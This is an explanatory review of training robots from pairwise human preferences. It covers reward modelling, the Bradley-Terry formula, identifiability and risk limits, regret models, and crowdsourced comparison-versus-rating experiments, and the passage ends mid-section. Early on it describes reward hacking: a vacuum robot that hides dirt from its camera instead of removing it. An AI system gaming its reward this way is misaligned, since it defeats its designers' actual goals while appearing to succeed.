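# Training robots from pairwise human preferences: ease, human error and safety

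## How a robot is trained from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Ordinarily, an engineer first writes a reward function, which gives each state and action a number. The robot then attempts the task many times, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize the total of these numbers. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

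In the preference-based version, a person watches pairs of segments and picks the better of each pair. Software estimates a reward function from these choices, so nobody has to write one, and the robot trains on the estimate. Researchers who recommend the method say that it takes little human time, that people without technical training can do it, and that a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to perform or describe it. How accurate these claims are depends a good deal on the details of the procedure.

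### The trouble with writing a reward

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses table-setting to show how much an instruction like "set the table carefully" involves: arranging the cutlery, handling fragile plates with care, working at a suitable speed, and keeping people nearby comfortable, for example by not pointing knives at them. An engineer has to express all of this as a function of camera images and joint positions, and decide how much delay to accept to avoid breaking a plate. When Torne and colleagues took the simpler approach of training a real robot arm on success and failure alone, it learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. A task with several stages yields few flawless attempts, so rewarding only those gives the algorithm little to learn from, while rewarding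 flawed attempts can reinforce the flaws.

A robot optimises the reward function its engineers wrote, even if that function doesn't capture what they wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when all the dirt is gone. Because it detects dirt only by camera, it may cover the dirt up instead of removing it, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey also describes other difficulties. A reward usually has to steer the robot towards the goal as well as define the goal, and small changes in the numbers can produce very different behaviour. When there are several aims, someone has to weight them, often without knowing the right weights. An outcome that must be avoided no matter what, such as a patient's death, should have a reward of minus infinity, but that breaks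 the standard algorithms, so the engineer uses an arbitrary finite number instead.

### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

One alternative is demonstration. A person performs the task by steering the robot or moving its arm, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the performance. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several problems with this approach. Demonstrations do not, in general, identify a single reward function. Someone must be able to do the task well, and the robot will struggle to outperform that person. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a robot. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes poor demonstrations to the awkwardness of remote control, the number of joints a robot may have, and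 the limits of human attention and thought.

A person can also give a rating, which places a single trajectory on a scale, such as a number or "good" and "bad". Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the rater has nothing to compare a lone behaviour with, so staying consistent depends entirely on the person. A comparison provides a reference point, because the person only has to say which of two trajectories or segments is better. However, a comparison gives less information than a demonstration. Bıyık points out that a demonstration records what the person did at every step, whereas a comparison gives a single answer about two stretches of behaviour, which is at most one bit if ties are ruled out.

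People could instead compare smaller things, such as two actions the robot could take at one moment. Wirth and colleagues consider this more demanding, because the person has to foresee where each action leads. With whole trajectories, the person can see the outcomes, and they call this type of preference "arguably the least demanding". It is harder for the algorithm, though, which has to work out which of the many steps in a trajectory made the person prefer it.

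Comparisons may also reveal implicit preferences, which are criteria that a person applies when judging behaviour but has not stated and may be unable to state. For example, a host might prefer one clip of a robot setting a table over another because the arm went round a guest instead of reaching across, though the host would not have thought to list that as a rule.

The word "implicit" has a second use in robotics, for signals that people give without meaning to instruct anyone. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network on the facial reactions of participants who watched a program perform a task badly. A wince is implicit feedback, but the person may be able to state the preference behind it at once ("don't drop the plates"). Conversely, someone who presses a button to choose a clip gives explicit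 feedback but may be acting on a criterion they could not name. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) follows this usage, classing comparison queries as explicit communication and gaze and facial reactions as implicit. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for preferences that the user has not stated but could, and that a model infers from the user's past behaviour by choosing from a written list.

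The largest body of evidence on whether people hold criteria they cannot articulate comes from outside robotics. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) draws on 317 million human judgments of creative texts. A model of people's choices agreed with those choices better than stated criteria did, and the gap remained with more criteria and stronger automated judges. The paper does not equate this gap with tacit knowledge. It recommends looking for other ways to learn such preferences, such as emulation or apprenticeship, rather than going back to collecting pairwise preferences.

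### The training loop

The procedure now in general use comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, tried it on simulated robots and Atari video games.

1. **Collect segments.** The robot acts under its current policy, which at the start is random. Software cuts the record into clips of one to two seconds.
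2. **Show a pair.** A query consists of two clips side by side and a question about which is better. A hundred segments already make 4,950 possible pairs, so the software has to select.
3. **Record the label.** The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs marked "can't tell".
4. **Fit the reward model.** This is a neural network that takes in an observation and an action and returns a number. Training adjusts it until its numbers account for the labels collected so far.
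5. **Train the policy.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's numbers in place of a hand-written reward.
6. **Go back to the first step.** The changed policy produces new behaviour, and so new segments to compare.

In practice these steps overlap. The robot keeps practising while a person labels comparisons, so the person doesn't have to keep pace with it. The reward model saves human effort by scoring all the behaviour nobody has looked at. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

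To select pairs in step 2, they trained several reward models on different random samples of the labels and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This is a simple form of active querying, which means choosing the pairs whose labels should help the robot learn most. They call their method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

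Clip length also involved a compromise. A longer clip was more useful than a shorter one, but less useful per frame. Cutting clips below a second or two saved people hardly any time, because they needed a moment to understand even the shortest clip.

### From answers to numbers

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and let $R(A)$ be the total it gives to segment $A$, the sum of $\hat r$ over every step in the segment. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

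$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a larger gap brings the probability closer to certainty.

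To fit the model, software minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person actually chose. For one pair it is

$$L = -\left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right],$$

where $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half for a tie, and $\mu_B$ is $1 - \mu_A$. The total loss adds this up over all the labelled pairs.

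Suppose the reward model currently gives segment $A$ a total of 3 and segment $B$ a total of 2. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, so the predicted probability that the person prefers $A$ is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. If the person chooses $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person chooses $B$, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31.

Training adjusts the totals to reduce the loss. After a choice of $B$, it lowers $R(A)$ and raises $R(B)$, each by the step size times 0.73, the probability the model gave to $A$. With a step size of 0.1, the totals move to about 2.93 and 2.07, and the predicted probability for $A$ falls from 0.73 to 0.70, so one label changes the estimate only slightly. A choice of $A$ would move the totals the other way and by less, because the multiplier would be 0.27, the probability the model gave to $B$. In a real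 system, a neural network computes the totals, so training adjusts the network's weights, which also changes the rewards of similar steps in clips nobody has compared.

The formula allows for human error, but it predicts that mistakes become extremely rare as the gap grows. With a gap of 10, the predicted chance of picking the worse clip is about one in 22,000. People make mistakes more often than that, even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed, without measuring it, that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted chance of a "wrong" choice at 5% or more however large the gap.

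The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. This is one of several limits on what labels can identify. Summing also means that the label applies to the clip as a whole, while the policy algorithm in step 5 uses the reward of each step, which no person judged. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch severely hampers learning. They updated the policy from whole segments instead, and their method consistently outperformed existing ones in simulated manipulation and walking tasks.

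### Asking during training, or beforehand

In online learning, people answer queries throughout training, as in the loop above. In offline learning, the software fits the reward model and trains the policy from a fixed set of trajectories and labels, with no further queries. Many systems fall in between. In a version described by Torne and colleagues, the software trains a policy, the robot tries it out, people label the new attempts, and the steps repeat.

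The argument for collecting comparisons throughout training is that a reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour people have judged. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all the labels at the beginning. On the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. Human error did not cause this, because the labels came from a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function. The longer version of the paper attributes the failure to the changing mix of situations the program meets as it learns. Labels on early play captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced behaviour nobody wanted. The program kept playing new games during this test, so the result is evidence about outdated labels but only indirect evidence about offline learning,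 where new attempts stop as well.

People's standards can also change. When Torne and colleagues had a robot fold shorts, the annotator at first looked at whether each fold happened at all. In later rounds, once the robot folded reliably, the annotator looked at wrinkles and alignment. Labels from the first round alone would have contained little about wrinkles.

The drawback is that people must stay available to answer queries. *SPLC* (2026), which concerns robots that move through crowds, presents offline learning as a response to the burden of continual queries, but adds that even offline, people often struggle to supply enough accurate labels. It instead generates the labels automatically from written criteria, which removes the labour of labelling but means that someone must again write the criteria.

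### Origins and spread

Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced it independently. The early methods surveyed by Wirth and colleagues mostly dealt with textbook problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. For these problems, 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough, and a program usually derived them from a known reward. Most methods that estimated a reward also relied on a list, drawn up in advance, of the features of behaviour that could matter. Drawing up that list takes expert knowledge, so part of the original difficulty remained.

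Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with deep neural networks, which required hundreds or thousands of labels. They wanted a method that non-experts could use without spending much time, for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They chose comparisons over scores mainly because they "found it much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons", but they were reporting their own experience and did not measure people's consistency. They did measure how the choice affected the algorithm, using a simulated teacher. On the simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

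With 700 human labels per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although training was less stable and each result with human labels comes from a single run. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer each query. For the Atari games, the longer version of the paper estimates that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work and cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing.

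In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 queries and less than an hour. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for this task. They answered the queries themselves, so the result doesn't show whether non-experts could train a robot this way. Contractors labelled the standard tasks, following written instructions. For Hopper's standard task, they were to judge first by movement to the right and use height as the tiebreaker. An instruction to prefer an "Ant" robot that was standing upright helped so much that human labels worked better than the simulated teacher's. These results are good evidence that people can use comparisons to teach a robot a goal they already have clearly in mind. They reveal little about implicit preferences, because the labellers had either a stated rule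 or a definite stunt to look for.

The method then spread to language models, where people compare pieces of text instead of clips, and it became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues say it played a decisive role in directing those models towards human objectives. They use the newer name more broadly, to cover ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons. Work on language models revived interest in training the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. *SP3O* (2026) does this with segments. It shows each pair to several evaluators and converts the share who prefer one segment into an estimate of the difference in total reward.

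The standard loop is also still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes it with the same formula and a fixed number of comparisons per round, but a model that processes images and text supplies the labels instead of a person. Physical robots have needed a larger change because a robot arm has to carry out every attempt in real time, whereas a language model can easily produce another answer. Torne and colleagues consider that the policy-training algorithm common in language-model work needs too many attempts for real robots, and they train their arms with methods that can reuse old recordings.

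## Theory: what a comparison can and cannot tell a robot

### What one answer is worth

A forced choice between two clips gives the robot at most one bit of information, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. This limit holds however people choose. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the main weakness of comparisons.

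People also make mistakes. If a person picks the wrong clip one time in ten, whichever clips they see, the uncertainty left after an answer is

$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the answer has supplied 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A person who guesses supplies nothing. An answer is also worth less when the software could have predicted it: if the software is already 90% sure which clip is better, the same person's answer adds only about 0.21 bits.

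Picking one reward function out of 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about 10 bits of information. If every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, that means ten answers from someone who never makes a mistake, or at least 19 on average from someone who is wrong one time in ten. But a question that splits the candidates evenly may still be useless in practice. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner would like to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the owner to compare 24.9 with 25.1 divides the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Methods for choosing informative questions therefore have to account for what people can perceive.

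A demonstration can give a robot much more information than a comparison. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both as choices from a set of options. In a comparison the set contains two trajectories, and in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have performed. With four possible moves per step, a ten-step demonstration picks one of about a million sequences, so it can provide at most 20 bits. The paper gives the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If two paths both end at the goal and only one crosses the rug, a person's choice between them shows that the robot should avoid the rug, but reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstrated path around the rug to the goal is evidence about both.

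The drawback is that the software has to assume what options the person had. If awkward controls prevent someone from making the movement they want, the software will treat the clumsy version as their preference. Even skilled control can mislead the software. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

Which format is more informative therefore depends on how accurate the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different levels of error on a navigation task. Demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person was accurate, and comparisons were more informative when the person was very error-prone. Someone who acts almost at random will usually demonstrate something uninformative, but a comparison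 can limit them to two options that are both worth asking about. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot using both sources should take demonstrations first, and Jeon and colleagues found the same order best in their simulations. Ghosal and colleagues advise against treating this as a general rule, because if the controls are bad enough, a demonstration may not be worth collecting.

### No way to answer "neither"

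Suppose clips $A$ and $B$ both last $T$ steps, and someone adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step. The difference between their totals, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses, becomes

$$(R(A) + cT) - (R(B) + cT) = R(A) - R(B),$$

so the probability of each answer stays the same for any value of $c$.

Two invented cases show why this matters for safety. In one kitchen, a robot arm carries a cup safely past a guest, at a distance of 60 centimetres in clip $A$ and 50 in clip $B$. In another, the arm carries a knife dangerously close to the guest's hand, passing 2 centimetres away in clip $A$ and 1 centimetre away in clip $B$. Suppose the rewards of the person comparing the clips total 3 and 2 for the cup, and −97 and −98 for the knife. The difference is 1 in each kitchen, so the model predicts that the person will choose $A$ with probability 0.73 in both, or about 730 times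 in a thousand answers. A reward model could therefore fit the knife labels while giving the 2-centimetre pass a high positive reward.

Comparing clips across the two kitchens would put all four clips in order, with the cup clips above the knife clips. But the limit of acceptable behaviour could still lie above all four clips, below all four, or in any of the three gaps between them. A "tie" button doesn't solve this, because two clips can tie by being equally good or equally bad. Finding the limit takes some further judgment or assumption, which methods that learn safety limits add.

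This result follows from algebra and holds for any rule that depends only on the difference between the totals of equally long clips. It does not extend to clips of different lengths. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length, including empty ones, determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. An empty clip gives the others a fixed reference point because its total is zero whatever constant is added to each step's reward. But a person can't watch an empty clip, and a two-second clip of a robot standing still can't replace it, because the constant applies to those two seconds as well. Even with the zero point fixed, somebody would have to decide which totals count as unsafe.

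Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless for training if every attempt lasts equally long, because it raises every total by the same amount. It does harm when an attempt can end early. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a grid on which a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. If 2 points are added to the reward for each step, the robot gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between equally long clips fit both reward functions equally well. In their experiments on tasks of this kind, the standard model performed very badly until they added a workaround.

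### Scale, noise and the price of risk

Researchers often add a number $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows the answers become error-free. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects the prediction. Large rewards with a careless person produce the same labels as small rewards with a careful one, so the software estimates scale and noise as a single quantity. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but changing the proportions between rewards can change it. The software estimates those proportions from how often people make mistakes.

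Suppose a robot carrying soup can take a slow route, which has a reward of 0, or a fast route. The fast route saves a minute half the time and ends in a spill, with a reward of −10, the other half. If the saved minute is worth 11 to the person, the fast route averages 0.5 and the robot should take it. If the minute is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the robot should go slowly. In both cases, a person who never makes mistakes will prefer the saved minute to the slow route, and the slow route to the spill. Because these preferences are the same, the robot can't learn from them whether the risk is worth taking. The rewards come from a proof by Knox and colleagues, and the soup is only an illustration.

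Mistakes supply the missing information if they follow the formula. With $\beta = 0.2$, the person picks the saved minute over the slow route 90.0% of the time if the minute is worth 11, and 85.8% if it is worth 9. They pick the slow route over the spill 88.1% of the time in either case. How readily the robot risks a spill then depends on which of these two questions people get wrong more often. Distinguishing 90.0% from 88.1% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,000 answers to each question.

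It also depends on why people make mistakes. Someone who errs only through distraction might press the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. They would then give the "right" answer to both questions 90% of the time, and software that assumes Bradley-Terry errors would conclude that the two gaps are equal. It would value the saved minute at 10, the break-even point, regardless of what the person thinks. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that Bradley-Terry errors reveal the size of the differences between rewards, while many other kinds of error do not. They also prove that perfectly consistent answers leave more reward functions possible than answers with Bradley-Terry errors do.

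A robot can learn about risk without relying on errors if people choose between gambles, meaning distributions over trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that these choices determine the relative sizes of the rewards for whole trajectories. In the soup example, someone would have to ask the person whether they prefer the slow route to one that spills half the time. A pair of clips shows one outcome of each route but not the odds.

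Another option is to measure $\beta$ separately. Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward function to pursue and count their errors. They found that assuming too much accuracy does more damage than assuming too little, because the software then overfits to mistakes. In a study with seven people, measuring accuracy helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made harder with slippery controls. It made little difference with comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The approach assumes that people judge by their own preferences as accurately as they follow an assigned reward function. A single $\beta$ also can't represent every bias. In the simulations, fitting it didn't help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

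### What people judge when they watch a clip

Each of these theorems begins by assuming that people answer according to a particular formula, and no proof can confirm that they do. The standard assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, which researchers call its partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. When chance plays no part, the regret of clip $A$ is

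$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right],$$

and the person tends to prefer the clip with less of it.

For example, a robot is 5 steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In clip $A$ it moves 2 steps towards the goal, and in clip $B$ it moves 2 steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. Clip $A$ ends 3 steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip $B$ ends 7 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose $A$ about 98% of the time.

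Knox and colleagues also give an example in which the two accounts predict opposite preferences. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The scrape is the only damage shown in either clip, so the standard model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash. When clips last only one or two seconds, many consequences will come after the clip ends.

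To test whether regret or partial return better explains people's choices, the researchers recruited participants online to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount. Participants learned these values as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. In training, regret led to near-optimal driving more often with about 18 to 90 answers, and both models always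 did from about 180 answers upwards.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers from a person who follows the regret model are enough to identify the best policies, even if the person never makes a mistake and the attempts vary in length. The standard model has no such guarantee. The theorem does not solve the problem of the guest in the kitchen, because the best available behaviour may still be unacceptable. Regret is also harder to use, since the software has to estimate the best possible behaviour for each candidate reward function as it learns.

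A person who judges by regret should mark down buying a lottery ticket even when it wins, unlike a person who judges by results. The delivery game had no such element of chance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that, without chance, regret makes the same predictions as a third account, based on how much a clip changes the expected total. The 2022 data therefore can't separate these two accounts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts a similar model, in which people judge a clip by the reward within it plus the reward they expect afterwards, and their expectations may be wrong.

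Partial return is still the usual assumption, but several recent papers depart from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories when simulating human labels and cites the delivery-game results as its reason for avoiding partial return. This removes part of the dispute, because partial return and regret give the same prediction when both trajectories begin in the same state and run to the end of a task with no randomness. The model in *SP3O* takes future reward into account but assumes that people know less about how the task works than the regret model assumes. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret account to text, arguing that people judge an unfinished answer by how it will probably continue and by the best alternative.

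The regret model also assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends, which is unrealistic for a robot in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge a clip by what they believe the robot can do. For example, a short road along a cliff edge may be a terrible choice for a clumsy driver even if it is a good one for a flawless driver. In their simulation, a robot moved around a grid with cliffs and took random actions a fixed share of the time. When that share was 30% or 50%, a simulated teacher who assumed perfect control did worse than one who knew the true figure, because the robot learned to walk near the edge and often fell off. At 10%, assuming perfect control gave the better result.

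They then showed people a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video, and asked them to compare 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, what someone has seen the robot do before can change how they label the same clips, and none of the standard formulas includes that.

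### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model, again using the delivery game with known rewards. Showing each clip's partial return or regret beside it moved answers towards the corresponding model, but no real system could do this because it would need the reward function it is meant to learn. The researchers then taught people to work out one of the two quantities themselves. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training moved answers significantly towards the intended model.

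Labels that fit a preference model more closely did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to follow partial return, the standard model, gave labels that fitted it well, but the software learned worse reward functions from their labels than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, which remain however closely people follow it.

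When participants were trained in one game and then judged clips from another, only the partial-return training carried over. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Regret training had less room to improve answers, because untrained people's answers were already closer to regret than the partial-return group's answers were to partial return after training. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects.

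These results complicate the claim that comparisons are easy for people. Untrained participants seem to easily judge by something like regret, but most software treats their answers as judgments of partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch, in which the numbers the software learns as rewards measure how far each action falls short of the best one. Correcting it requires either using a model that needs more computation or teaching people to do arithmetic before they answer.

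## Experiments that set comparisons against numeric ratings

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons seemed more consistent. The usual explanation is that people use scales differently. One person gives a 9 to work that another would give a 6, and someone may become stricter or more lenient during a session. *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* adds that ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale. It also cites evidence that comparisons are quicker and simpler for people, though only "in specific cases".

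Suppose two people watch the same three clips of a robot putting down a plate and score each clip out of ten.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for clip A | 10 | 4 |
| Score for clip B | 8 | 3 |
| Score for clip C | 6 | 2 |
| Better of A and B | A | A |
| Better of B and C | B | B |
| Better of A and C | A | A |

The two raters never give a clip the same score, but they agree on which clip is better in every pair. If rater 1 had seen only clip C and rater 2 only clip A, software that pooled their scores would rank C above A, 6 to 4.

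Software can partly correct for this. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, describe the simplest correction, which subtracts each person's average score from their scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the example, this makes the two sets of scores identical. But it works only if both people saw material of similar quality and each kept to one scale throughout. If rater 2 gave low scores because the clips were worse, the correction removes a real difference.

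"Easier" can also mean that an answer takes less time, that the person feels less effort, that fewer answers are wrong, or that the robot ends up performing better. These don't always go together. Someone who guesses answers quickly and without effort but may be wrong, and a robot may learn more from many rough answers than from a few careful ones.

### Seven crowdsourced tasks

One could argue that scores must be at least as good as comparisons, because anyone can see which of two scores is higher. If people compared two things by scoring each in their heads, asking them to compare directly could not make their answers more accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

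The researchers recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker to score items or to compare pairs of them. In one task, some workers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while others looked at two photographs and chose the older person. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores was higher, counting a tie as half an error. Two tasks, judging advertising taglines and how relevant images were to the search term "Internet", had no right answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with each other.

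The researchers later revised some of the results. These are the figures from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
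| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had a lower error than ratings in six of the seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. The advantage was clear for circles and piano notes. In the other tasks it was four percentage points or less, and with about 50 people in each group and no significance tests, some of those gaps could be due to chance. The two tasks that depended on opinion, which are the closest to judging a robot's behaviour, gave opposite results.

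Comparing was also quicker in every task, but the times are medians for a whole task, and each comparison covers two items. If each of the ten photographs appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared gave five answers in 31 seconds, or about 6 seconds each, while those who scored gave ten answers in 70 seconds, or 7 seconds each. Most of the time saved would then come from giving fewer answers.

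### When comparing gives the better estimate

A comparison gives at most one bit of information and a score can give more, so the method with the lower error rate is not necessarily the better choice. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each method can recover the true qualities of a set of items.

Suppose there are $d$ items and people give $n$ answers, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. A score equals the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the difference between the two qualities, and the person picks whichever item then seems better. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. With scores, the best possible method of estimation has an average squared error per item, in the worst case, of

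$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

With comparisons, the error lies between

$$b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on the noise and on how far apart the qualities can be, but not on $n$ or $d$. Once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, collecting more reduces both errors at the same rate and does not change which method is better. Comparing is sure to be better if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scoring is sure to be better if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

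Between these limits, which are far apart, the theorem does not establish which method is better. With the constants in the 2014 paper, it guarantees that comparing is better only if a score is at least nine times as noisy as a comparison, and that scoring is better only if a comparison is at least 70 times as noisy as a score.

The crowdsourcing results do not settle whether a single comparison is noisier than a single score. Subtracting one score from another combines the noise of both, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$. When direct comparisons have fewer errors than converted scores, it follows only that $\sigma$, the noise of a single comparison, is less than $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or about 1.4 times the noise of one score.

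The researchers also tested the estimates directly on three of the tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For piano notes, the squared error was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For city distances, it was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. Scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

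The result for city distances calls for caution. The order estimated from scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.085, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order, the same error rate that the 2014 paper gave for individual scores in this task. The 2015 version and the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016), give that rate as 20% but still report a tau of 0.085.

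A robot choosing between outcomes that are sure to happen needs to know only their order of preference. To weigh a risk, as in the example of the robot carrying soup, it also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and comparing had a less consistent advantage there. Shah and colleagues advise anyone choosing between the methods to try both on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise.

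### Judging images

Image-quality researchers have tested the two methods under more controlled conditions. Mantiuk and colleagues took ten photographs and made six altered versions of each, using three strengths of compression and three of sharpening. Seventeen people rated the images on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "bad", and 11 people chose the better image in each pair. Everyone repeated the experiment three times on different days.

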